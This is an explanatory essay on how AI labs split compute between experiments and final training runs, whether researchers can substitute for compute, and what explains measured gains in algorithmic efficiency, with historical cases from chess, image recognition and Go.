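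The other 90%, often called spending on experiments, also covers synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, checked whether OpenAI was unusual by looking at MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their research compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. They estimated the FLOP in the final runs of the companies' released models and converted it into dollars, using likely chip prices and allowing for chips seldom running at their full rated speed.

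Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) used records of chip time rather than estimates in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*. They found that development took 6.85 million of the 8.34 million chip-hours used for Olmo 3, a family of open language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

| Developer | Total research compute | Share used for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
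| Olmo 3 | 8.34 million chip-hours | 17.8% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

One would expect companies behind the frontier to devote a larger share to final runs, since they can copy what already works. MiniMax does, but Z.ai does not. About 40% of MiniMax's final-run spending comes from a single video model, whose cost Denain and Wu could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Without that model, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. Denain and Wu don't think three companies are enough to show whether copying saves on experiments.

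The company figures are in dollars. FLOP may be split less unevenly between experiments and final runs, because chips sit idle more during experiments, while researchers fix errors or prepare the next run. If experiments used chips half as efficiently as final runs, they would account for about 82% of OpenAI's FLOP, compared with 90% of its spending.

For Olmo 3, trials took 68.5% of the chip time for pretraining, where the final run is very large. In the next stage, when developers train the model further on selected data, trials took 97.5% of the chip time, or 39 chip-hours for every chip-hour of the final runs. In an earlier project that was mostly pretraining, trials had taken only about half of the total. Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to the number of stages, each with its own settings and data to choose. Olmo 3 had at least six main cycles of experiments, compared with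 one for training that consists only of pretraining. These figures exclude 4.9 million chip-hours used to generate training data on a different supercomputer.

Even if Barnett's figures are right as far as they go, laboratories use much more compute than he counts. If OpenAI paid $2 an hour for each H100 and got 15% of its rated speed, the $4.5 billion that didn't go to final runs would have bought about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, some 800 times the total for all 36 innovations. On the same assumptions about speed, even the trials for Olmo 3 used more than twice the total for the 36 innovations.

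Most of this compute doesn't go to inventing algorithms. Developers also use it to choose learning rates, compare mixtures of data, repeat runs that crashed and generate text for later training. But some of this work should count as part of invention, because a method published by someone else is of little use until a developer has found out how to combine it with everything else in the model. The compute a company needs to be the first to use a new algorithm at scale is therefore probably well above Barnett's figure, and far below the company's whole compute budget. OpenAI doesn't publish a list of its inventions, so nobody can calculate its average compute per invention.

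The spending does show that companies believe experiments are worth the money, because they put most of their research compute into experiments when they could use it for a larger final run or for paying customers. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, even though its final run was smaller. But we can't tell from this how much invention would continue if companies had a tenth of the compute.

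### Can researchers replace compute?

Barnett expects researchers under a cap to plan their experiments more carefully, which means replacing compute with thought. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how far one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that wants to do the same research at the lowest cost will raise its ratio of compute to staff by σ%. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and a large increase in one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one eventually limits research. If σ is 0, they work only in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers.

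The value of σ hardly matters for small changes but matters a lot for large ones. The table below shows how much research effort increases if labour grows and experiment compute stays the same, assuming that compute and labour start out equally important.

| Elasticity (σ) | Twice the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.47 times | 35 times |
| 1 | 1.41 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 1.33 times | 2 times |
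| 0 | No change | No change |

More researchers could plausibly reduce the compute needed to invent an algorithm, by choosing experiments more carefully and learning from small runs what they would otherwise have to test in large ones. But ideas have to be tested eventually, and it may be impossible to predict by thought alone what will happen in a large model.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from how four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) divided their resources between 2014 and 2024. If a company keeps its research costs as low as it can, then:

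ln(K / H) = σ × ln(w / r) + constant

K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. Over those years, compute became much cheaper relative to staff. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, σ is large. Whitfill and Wu fitted the formula to 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and let the constant differ between companies. They estimated σ = 2.58, which means compute and researchers are strong substitutes.

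This treats a FLOP of experiments as equally useful whatever the size of the frontier models. That may be wrong, since an experiment large enough to guide the training of GPT-2 might tell researchers little about GPT-4. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced research compute with the number of experiments near the frontier that a company could afford:

E = x × K / T

T is the compute the company used for training models, and x accounts for learning from smaller runs. If an experiment a thousandth of the size of a frontier run is as informative as the full run, x is 1,000. The estimate of σ was now −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero implies that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra frontier experiments.

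The two estimates differ so much because training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper. A FLOP became cheaper relative to an hour of a researcher's time, while a frontier experiment became more expensive. In both versions, companies shifted spending from staff towards compute, which looks like substitution if compute was getting cheaper and complementarity if experiments were getting more expensive.

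The choice between the two versions depends on how well small experiments predict large ones, and the data aren't enough to determine that. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied the same ratio to every company and year. This makes K / T constant, so the number of frontier experiments never changes. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

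Epoch AI's estimates suggest that the ratio was also far too low, since most of what OpenAI recorded as training probably went to experiments. If it was too low by the same factor everywhere, the error would change only the constant in the formula. But the ratio can change quickly. Olmo 3's developers used about 4.6 hours of trials for each hour of final runs, compared with about one in their earlier project.

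The evidence for substitution is also weaker than it looks from the estimate of 2.58. Whitfill and Wu report that their results stayed much the same when they varied the data and methods. But changing how they calculated the price of compute cut the estimate to 0.89, slightly on the complements side of 1. Using only data from 2020 onward cut it to 1.49, with a margin of error wide enough to include 1. The estimates from the second version stayed well below 1, ranging from −0.77 to 0.13.

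Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a more recent economic model, leaves out experiment compute but notes that it could be a strong complement to research labour.

Other researchers have assumed a value of σ. In the main version of their forecast, Whitfill and colleagues treat experiment compute as the only input to algorithmic progress, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. When they add human researchers as a second input and set σ to 1, the growth in task length falls by about 45% instead of 50%. On that assumption, continued hiring makes up for only a small part of the lost compute.

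A survey in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a rough idea of how researchers value compute and people. OpenAI asked its staff what they would give up to keep their AI coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its people. If these losses would be equally harmful and σ is 1, compute accounts for about 60% of research effort and people for 40%. But the answers don't show whether σ is 1, because they cover only one trade and σ depends on how the value of each input changes as it becomes scarce.

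A company could estimate σ by giving its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues recommend this but admit that it would be expensive. Using AI agents as the extra labour would be cheaper. The company could also ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, which would be cheaper still. Their answers could show whether σ is close to zero, but could hardly distinguish a σ of 1 from a σ of 2.58, because doubling labour adds 41% to research effort in the first case and 47% in the second. To tell them apart, the company would have to increase labour many times over while holding compute fixed, which is far easier with AI agents than with people.

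## How much of the fall in training compute came from new ideas?

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency measure how much compute new ideas saved, which Barnett's catalogue cannot show because it gives every innovation the same weight. Hernandez and Brown found that by 2019 a network could match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, with 1/44 of the training compute, so the compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that language models became 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023, a gain of nearly threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Ho also led, puts the rate at about sixfold a year.

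Much of this gain seems to have come from two ideas that became more valuable as training runs grew, and another large part from better training data. Since about 2024, changes to post-training have probably mattered more than either.

### How researchers estimate the rate

The simplest method is to choose a level of performance, find the models that reached it, and see how their training compute fell over time. In an article for Epoch AI, Ho explains that this often goes wrong because few models perform at the same level, so a single pair can produce an absurd rate. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency grew fivefold every month, it would grow about 240 million-fold (5^12) in a year.

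The alternative is to fit a formula to many models at once. The sixfold estimate uses this one:

performance = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much performance improves with compute, and b is how good the methods and data are. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer needs e^(Δb / k) times less compute to reach the old level of performance.

To estimate k, Ho and colleagues needed models that differed in size but not in method. They used three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models:

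e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 5.9

The answer depends heavily on k. Taken separately, the three generations give rates of 5-, 4- and 20-fold a year, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. The highest rate comes from Llama 3.1, where extra compute seemed to help least, so the formula attributes more of the improvement to methods. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out.

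The 2024 estimate did not separate out families of similar models, and it assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill, who also worked on the estimates of whether researchers can replace compute, objected that the amount of compute developers choose to use may depend on how good their methods are. If developers with excellent methods tend to train smaller models, because they can get the result they want with less compute, small models will do unusually well compared with large ones. The fit will then underestimate how useful compute is and attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time. If the best developers tend to have the most chips, the error is in the opposite direction. Ho accepts that the true growth rate could be as little as one ninth of his estimate, and calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

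Ho still thinks that efficiency improves several-fold a year, because different methods agree on that much. In one direct comparison, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b took about the same training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year. His best guess for all training, including post-training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

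### Removing the improvements one at a time

If thousands of small inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain, researchers should be able to find many of them. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to do this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They ran ablations on a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapping one part at a time for an alternative, usually an older one, and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

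| Improvement | What it changes | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising before each layer, not after | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | How training updates the parameters | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary position encoding | How the model represents word order | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU | A function applied inside each layer | 1.17-fold |
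| Newer learning-rate schedules | How large the updates are at each stage | Under 1.05-fold |

These gains are modest, and their combined effect is smaller than their product. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four parts together, to get something like the Transformer of 2017, they measured a 1.33-fold difference, whereas multiplying the individual gains predicted 3.55-fold. Between their modern Transformer and the kind of network that came before Transformers, they measured a 7.9-fold difference, compared with a predicted 21.7-fold.

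Removing a new part from a neural network hurts performance by more than the part itself contributed, because parts work best with others from the same period. Similarly, a Ford Model T engine might run far worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because nothing around it fits. This test would lead you to overestimate how much of the car's improvement came from the engine. The NanoGPT speedrun mostly avoids this problem, since each new record builds on all the earlier changes.

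Some improvements were hard to test on such a small model, and for these Gundlach and colleagues used published estimates. Mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token, is worth about twofold. Better data is worth up to about threefold and better ways of splitting text into tokens about 1.6-fold. With the measured 7.9-fold, the total is:

7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 ≈ 76

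That leaves a factor of about 290 between the improvements they could identify and the 22,000-fold estimate.

### An advantage that grows with scale

The missing factor could be in improvements that are worth more in large runs than in small ones. To look for these, Gundlach and colleagues trained networks of many sizes. They compared Transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a widely used type of recurrent network before 2017. For each loss, they subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the unpredictability in text that no model can remove. They found that what remained was proportional to:

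- C^(−0.093) for the modern Transformer
- C^(−0.067) for the LSTM

Ten times the training compute cuts the Transformer's remaining loss by 19% and the LSTM's by 14%. The ratio of the compute the LSTM needs to what the Transformer needs for the same loss therefore grows about 2.4-fold each time the Transformer's training compute grows tenfold. The experiments covered part of this growth, with the ratio rising from 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 to 29 at a loss of 4.4.

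The other improvements barely changed the slope. It was nearly the same for the modern Transformer as for the 2017-style one, and nearly the same for Transformers trained with AdamW as for those trained with plain gradient descent.

Gundlach and colleagues found that correcting a mistake in the scaling laws is another improvement whose benefit grows with scale. A developer with a given amount of compute has to choose between training a bigger model and training on more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any extra compute on size, so that with ten times the compute, a model would have about 5.4 times as many parameters and train on only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that parameters and text should grow in about equal proportion, and named the model they trained by this rule Chinchilla.

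For a run with GPT-3's compute, the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues use for the two rules give very different models:

| | Parameters | Training text (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan rule | 500 billion | 100 billion |
| Chinchilla rule | 25 billion | 2 trillion |

By the same formulas, the Chinchilla model would need about an eleventh of the compute to reach the same loss. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the saving is only 3.7-fold. Later work traced the mistake to the small models that Kaplan and colleagues had used, parameters they had not counted, and a fixed warm-up period at the start of each run. At the sizes they tested, their rule was almost as good as the right one, which helps explain why nobody noticed the mistake. It is unclear how many developers followed their rule. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, was between the two rules.

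Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as a typical training run for a notable model of 2023:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

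The shares are on a log scale because the gains multiply, so a 100-fold gain counts twice as much as a tenfold one. The total is about 2.1-fold a year, compared with nearly threefold in the 2024 estimate, and it leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Better data, better tokenizers, many small changes or an error in the slopes could account for that factor.

On these figures, two changes account for 88% of the progress. The Transformer was introduced in 2017, and much of the gain measured since then came from using it in larger training runs. Developers who kept their training runs small missed most of that gain. At 10^16 FLOP, efficiency may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain that chips would have made under Moore's law.

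The weak point is the extrapolation. The final experiments ran for three days on eight graphics chips, with Transformers of up to 29 million parameters, so each used at most about 2 × 10^17 FLOP. The 2023 figure is nearly five orders of magnitude higher. Gundlach and colleagues tested what happens if the difference between the two slopes is wrong by 25% in either direction. If they keep the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, where they have data, the total gain ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. If they change the slope alone and let the whole curve move, it ranges from 17-fold to over two million. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for most of the gain in every case, so their share of it is less uncertain than its total size.

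The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and almost nobody has done the same for LSTMs. With equal effort, an LSTM might scale better than the one in these experiments. Something similar happened with plain gradient descent, which people long considered much worse than Adam for training Transformers, until researchers found settings that nearly closed the gap. Part of the Transformer's 352-fold advantage could reflect work done on it after 2017.

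### The choice of baseline

If an improvement helps more at larger scales, the measured rate of progress depends on the method you compare with. A developer might train a series of Transformers with mixture of experts, each with more compute than the last, without changing the method. Compared with LSTMs trained to the same performance, efficiency grows 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage widens as the runs grow. Compared with ordinary Transformers, the gain stays at twofold, so the growth rate is zero. Both numbers are correct, but only the second measures whether the developer's methods are getting better.

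Ho's fits can't detect this difference, because they assume that a better method is worth the same factor at every scale. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this in the later paper and say they did not have enough data to test it. A fit could separate the two effects if it included models trained at different dates with the same compute. If the later ones were no better, the fit would show no progress. But the largest runs grew almost every year, so the effects of date and compute are hard to separate in practice.

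The choice of baseline also matters when an AI company reports fast progress. Davidson guesses that companies compare new methods with their own from a few months earlier. Training runs don't grow much in a few months, so old ideas that help more at larger scale add little to the measured rate. If he is right, a company's report of threefold progress a year is better evidence of new ideas than the same rate measured against the LSTMs of 2012. Davidson has asked companies to publish the data that would settle this.

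### Better data

Ho has another reason to doubt that better algorithms explain the estimates. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient to train as GPT-2, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier. But their designs are not that different. Both are Transformers, though DeepSeek-V3 adds mixture of experts and changes to attention and position encoding. Their training text differs much more. GPT-2 was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while developers now filter their text heavily, pay experts to write examples and generate more with other models.

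An experiment in September 2026 compared the two sources of progress. It took one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained a model on every combination of recipe and collection. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a predecessor of Olmo 3. The oldest collection was OpenWebText, a copy of GPT-2's data with about 9 billion tokens, and the newest was UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a classifier to pick out the text that improves a model most. Loss cannot be compared between models trained on different text, so the experiment scored each model on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

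At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data had the same effect as using 12.0 times the compute, and six years of better model recipes had the same effect as 3.7 times. On a log scale, about two-thirds of the gain came from data. The gains overlap, as they did in the ablations. The 2025 recipe and data together improved on the 2019 pair by about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, rather than the 44-fold found by multiplying the separate gains.

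This rate is about half the 2024 estimate, but there are good reasons it might be too low for the largest models. The runs were less than a ten-millionth the size of today's largest, too small to gain from improvements whose benefits grow with scale. Many model improvements also don't help small runs because they stop large runs from failing, reduce the compute needed for long texts, or keep thousands of chips busy. The experimenters therefore think recipes mattered mainly because they made it possible to use more compute.

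The estimated gain from better data may be too high for large models. A small model can store little, so it benefits a lot from careful selection, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. The estimate also depends on the tests used. The Pile, a large collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and patents, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because little of that material helps with simple questions in English. The Pile might have done better than OpenWebText on a coding test.

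Data can't explain much of the 22,000-fold figure, however, because that estimate is based on how well models predict a fixed body of text, and better training data helps little with this. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction can explain most of the fall in the compute needed for a given loss. Data matters much more for estimates based on benchmarks, such as the sixfold one, and explanations of those have to include post-training as well.

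Better data can also depend on new ideas, since somebody had to work out how to train the classifier that selected UltraFineWeb. But most of the collections in the experiment are selections from the same archive of web pages, and choosing more carefully from a fixed archive can only help so much. Synthetic text or new material from experts might raise that limit, but the experiment included neither.

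### What is left for new ideas

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes sorts progress in language models into five kinds. The first is improvement of the learning algorithm itself, including the network's design and the way training updates the parameters. He thinks the Transformer and the right settings for it were important, and that everything else in this category since 2018 has added up to less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. His other kinds are:

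- Methods that make long inputs practical, which he thinks are very important but cannot put a number on.
- Optimisations for particular hardware. These can be worth a lot compared with a careless first version, but there is a ceiling, since no program can use more than 100% of a chip.
- Better data, including distillation from larger models.
- Changes such as reasoning and the handling of images, which he does not think can be measured as efficiency.

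Byrnes checked this against nanochat, a small open project by AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that trains a model as good as GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Karpathy put the training cost at $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a 600-fold fall in seven years. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, optimisations for 2.5 and better data for 8. Excluding hardware, the gain is 100-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year. The breakdown is a guess he made to see whether his account was plausible, and other values could equally multiply to 600.

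Byrnes wrote that he has no experience of training language models and asked for corrections. He first estimated the gains since 2018, excluding the Transformer and Chinchilla, at 3- to 5-fold, and raised this to tenfold after readers objected. One reader listed 15 techniques from recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. The same reader said that Muon, the optimiser from the speedrun, gave about a twofold gain by itself. Gundlach and colleagues left out most of these techniques on purpose, because they were only trying to explain progress up to 2023.

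The same reader pointed out that Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model, matched two families of open models from 2023 on a common-sense test with about a tenth of their compute. He thought this showed that DeepMind had better algorithms. Byrnes replied that Gopher had trained on about 20 times as much text from books, so its data could explain the gap. Since DeepMind never trained Gopher on the open models' data, the comparison can't show whether the gap came from algorithms or data.

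Another reader argued that reasoning should count as efficiency, because a small model that has learned to reason can match a much larger one that has not. Epoch AI counts it this way, which fits the definition of compute-equivalent gain. Byrnes's tenfold figure excludes reasoning, so it is not evidence that total progress was slow.

The main disagreement is with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that improvements in methods and hardware use were probably worth about fourfold a year. Over seven years, this would be more than 16,000-fold. Readers pointed out that Amodei was describing the current rate, and that the rate may have been lower in the past. Byrnes suspects that some of the fourfold gain is double counting. For example, a company's training runs might use 60% of its chips' rated speed. When the company buys more chips, communication between them becomes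 harder and the figure drops to 40%. If engineers then get it back to 60%, the company may record a 1.5-fold gain from better methods, even though it uses its chips no better than before. Anyone who multiplies that gain by the growth in the number of chips counts the same progress twice.

### Progress without larger training runs

In December 2026, Kaplan, first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He said that most Claude models of 2026 took under 10^26 FLOP, many of them considerably less. That figure includes post-training, according to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the training compute of frontier models, roughly halved his estimate for the Claude Opus 4 series. He also noted that the largest models, such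 as Fable and Mythos, could have used more, since Kaplan wrote only "most".

Anthropic advanced the frontier with runs smaller than the largest ones of 2025, which is hard to explain with scale-dependence alone. If progress came mainly from old ideas helping more in larger runs, it should slow when runs stop growing. Anthropic could not have made this advance just by using the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule at a larger scale.

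Large gains from post-training would fit both Kaplan's statement and the low rates found in the experiments, because neither the ablations nor the comparison of recipes and data covered post-training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives Anthropic's own figures for the size of these gains. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. Mowshowitz concludes from OpenAI's loss figures that, apart from the greater size of GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 also came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

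Better data is another possible explanation, especially the kinds of data the experiment left out. Companies spend billions of dollars a year on material from experts and on practice environments for reinforcement learning, and neither requires a larger training run. Ho thinks improvements in data explain recent progress at roughly constant compute better than scale-dependence does.

If Anthropic trained some of its models on the outputs of larger ones, a method called distillation, those models needed more compute than the disclosed figure suggests. The compute for the larger models would not appear in the smaller models' totals, so part of the apparent saving would be compute that Anthropic used on another model. Nesov, speculating from outside the company, thinks this may have happened with Opus 4.8, which he guesses learned partly from Mythos 5.

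Researchers may also have found new methods that help mainly in large runs. Gundlach and colleagues mention better ways of increasing the number of experts in a mixture-of-experts model as one candidate. Such a method could help a lot at 10^25 FLOP and hardly at all at 10^19, where the public experiments stop. It would still be a new idea, but outsiders would see only that Anthropic's models had improved. Nesov estimates from the published loss curves that new pretraining methods became available in 2026 and gave about a threefold gain.

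Pretraining progress at OpenAI also seems to have sped up. METR estimates, according to Radar Digital, that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, though measures of capability have not sped up as much. Better methods, better data and larger runs would all lower the loss, and companies usually keep their training compute secret, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. The philosopher Toby Ord has questioned whether the shape of OpenAI's loss curve is real, and OpenAI acknowledges that it measured loss on a small amount of text.

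Anthropic's statement has the same limitation, because a total for training compute does not show whether the gains came from a few large ideas, many small ones or better data. Anthropic's researchers know how much each change was worth in their own runs, and Kaplan's claim that algorithms dominated presumably rests on that knowledge. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he cannot see their figures. If he is right, Anthropic's rate may also overstate the rate for the field.

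## Have ideas waited for hardware, or hardware for ideas?

Outsiders can rerun many older breakthroughs because the methods are public and work on different computers, but they can't rerun Anthropic's experiments. An ability can come late because nobody has the idea, the compute, or the data. In image recognition, the main ideas came decades before the compute and the data. In chess, home computers were fast enough to match the world champion about ten years before anyone wrote a program good enough to do it on one. In Go and in reasoning with language models, developers first succeeded with a lot of compute and then found ways to use much less.

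### Chess

The first chess programs tried to imitate how people think about the game. According to *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999), the first sign that fast hardware might work better came in the late 1970s from a program called Chess 4.5. IBM followed this approach with Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 custom chess chips that could examine about 200 million positions a second. On 11 May 1997 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, resigned the last game of his match against Deep Blue.

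Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, tested how much computing a better program would have needed. He took Stockfish 8, the 2016 version of the free chess program, and made it play against copies of itself that could examine fewer positions. His follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, gives the results as Elo ratings, which chess players calculate from the results of games:

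| Positions examined per move | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 |
| 137,000 | 2977 |
| 68,000 | 2802 |
| 4,300 | 1903 |

Kasparov's rating was about 2850, so Stockfish 8 would have needed to examine roughly 80,000 positions per move to match him. Deep Blue examined 2,500 times as many every second. The work per position varies, but most of the difference comes from Stockfish skipping more of the moves that don't matter.

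Hippke first estimated that Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level on a home computer from 1994, and later corrected this to 1997. The programs people had on home computers reached that level in about 2006. Even the corrected date may be too late, because by Hippke's benchmarks a cheap 1995 processor examines 6,200 positions a second. At that rate it would need 13 seconds to examine 80,000, and tournament games allow about three minutes a move. None of these dates is precise, since ratings from games between programs don't match human ratings exactly.

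Running an old program on a new computer also shows large gains from algorithms. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke found that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much compute to play as well as Stockfish 13, from 2021. Good home processors became about eight times as fast over those years, enough to close 30–50% of the rating gap, and better algorithms account for the rest. He tested only very short games. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) found that chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades. Her estimates are very noisy but consistent with hardware accounting for half of that gain.

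When an old and a new chess program play each other on the same computer, the result can depend on which computer they use. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* suggests playing one match on the old program's hardware and another on the new program's, since programmers write for the machines of their time. An improvement that helps only on new hardware would have been useless earlier. Stockfish 8 plays very well on old hardware, so its ideas would have been useful in 1997. Neural networks depend more on modern machines. Leela Chess Zero, a program that learns as AlphaZero did, needs about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000 on a 1990s processor, and its larger networks may not run on old computers.

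Even so, writing Stockfish 8 might not have been possible in 1997. Its developers test each change by playing thousands of fast games, which takes far more computing than playing one opponent. They could also learn from other people's work. Robert Houdart, who wrote the strongest program of 2013, told an interviewer that twenty years earlier he would have had to invent every part himself, but that he could now find techniques and working examples on the internet. Grace could not confirm that this sharing sped up progress. Ratings rose steadily for decades, jumped in 2008 and then stayed flat until she wrote.

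### Image recognition

Most parts of a modern image classifier are much older than AlexNet. According to *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020), backpropagation, which works out how each parameter contributed to a network's errors, was invented in 1963 and reinvented in 1976 and 1988. Convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns all over an image, date from 1982. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues combined the two in a network that read handwritten digits from postal codes.

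In 2022 Andrej Karpathy rebuilt this network to find out how much modern ideas would have improved it. The original data no longer exist, so he shrank images from a later collection of digits to the same size. The 1989 network had made 102 errors on 2,007 test digits, and his copy made 82. He then added newer techniques one after another:

| Version | Errors on 2,007 digits |
|---|---|
| Copy of the 1989 network | 82 |
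| Newer error measure and update rule | 72 |
| Also trained on slightly shifted copies of the digits | 43 |
| Also with dropout and a simpler function in each neuron | 32 |
| 1989 method with seven times the data | 54 |
| All the newer techniques with seven times the data | 24 |

Modern ideas, such as switching off random parts of a network during training to stop it from memorising the examples (dropout), cut the errors by about 60% without any new data. They also made training about four times as long, so the original three-day run would have taken nearly twelve days. More data alone cut the errors by about a third. Karpathy then ran out of easy improvements. He thought that further large gains would take a bigger network, and that someone with modern ideas in 1989 would have needed a bigger computer to achieve them.

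AlexNet shows how much bigger. The 1989 network saw 167,693 images during training, counting repeats, and processed each with about 64,000 multiply-and-add steps. At six FLOP per step, the same rule as for language models, this comes to:

167,693 × 64,000 × 6 ≈ 6.4 × 10^10 FLOP

Cannell's figure for AlexNet is about 8 million times larger. At the speed of LeCun's workstation, training AlexNet would have taken about 60,000 years. Even with the methods of 2019, which reached AlexNet's accuracy with 1/44 of the compute, training would have taken about 1,500 years.

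Better ideas could still have brought the breakthrough forward. If computers double in speed every two years, a 44-fold cut in the computation needed is equivalent to about 11 years of hardware progress, so the methods of 2019 could have matched AlexNet in about 2001. But there would have been no suitable data then. AlexNet learned from ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li came up with in 2006, according to VentureBeat.

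Researchers also needed a different kind of computer. Ordinary processors carry out instructions one after another and keep fetching data from memory, which makes them slow at multiplying the large tables of numbers in a neural network. Graphics chips, built for video games and film, do many simple calculations at once, and researchers began to use them for neural networks in the 2000s. Hooker notes that in 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to recognise cats, and a year later another team solved the same task with two cores and four graphics chips. LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, agrees that the available hardware and software greatly influenced the field.

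### Go

Go programs were still weak long after Deep Blue. Grace found that they had improved by about one stone a year for three decades, a stone being the unit of handicap a stronger player gives a weaker one. About half of this improvement came from hardware, but each increase in hardware helped less than the last. In the middle of the range, a program with doubled compute beat the original about 65% of the time, and the advantage was smaller for stronger programs.

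John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, thought that Go programs lacked an idea. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007), he says that people divide a Go position into parts, analyse each part and then consider how the parts interact. Chess programs can't do this either, but they make up for it by doing thousands or millions of times as much computation as people do. He expected researchers to overcome this "scandalous weakness" sooner or later.

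They did so within nine years, by a different route. AlphaGo succeeded in 2016 by combining search with neural networks that suggested moves and judged positions. A year later, AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaZero, reached the same level with an eighth of the compute, according to *The Colliding Exponentials of AI* (2020), which takes the figure from OpenAI's work on efficiency.

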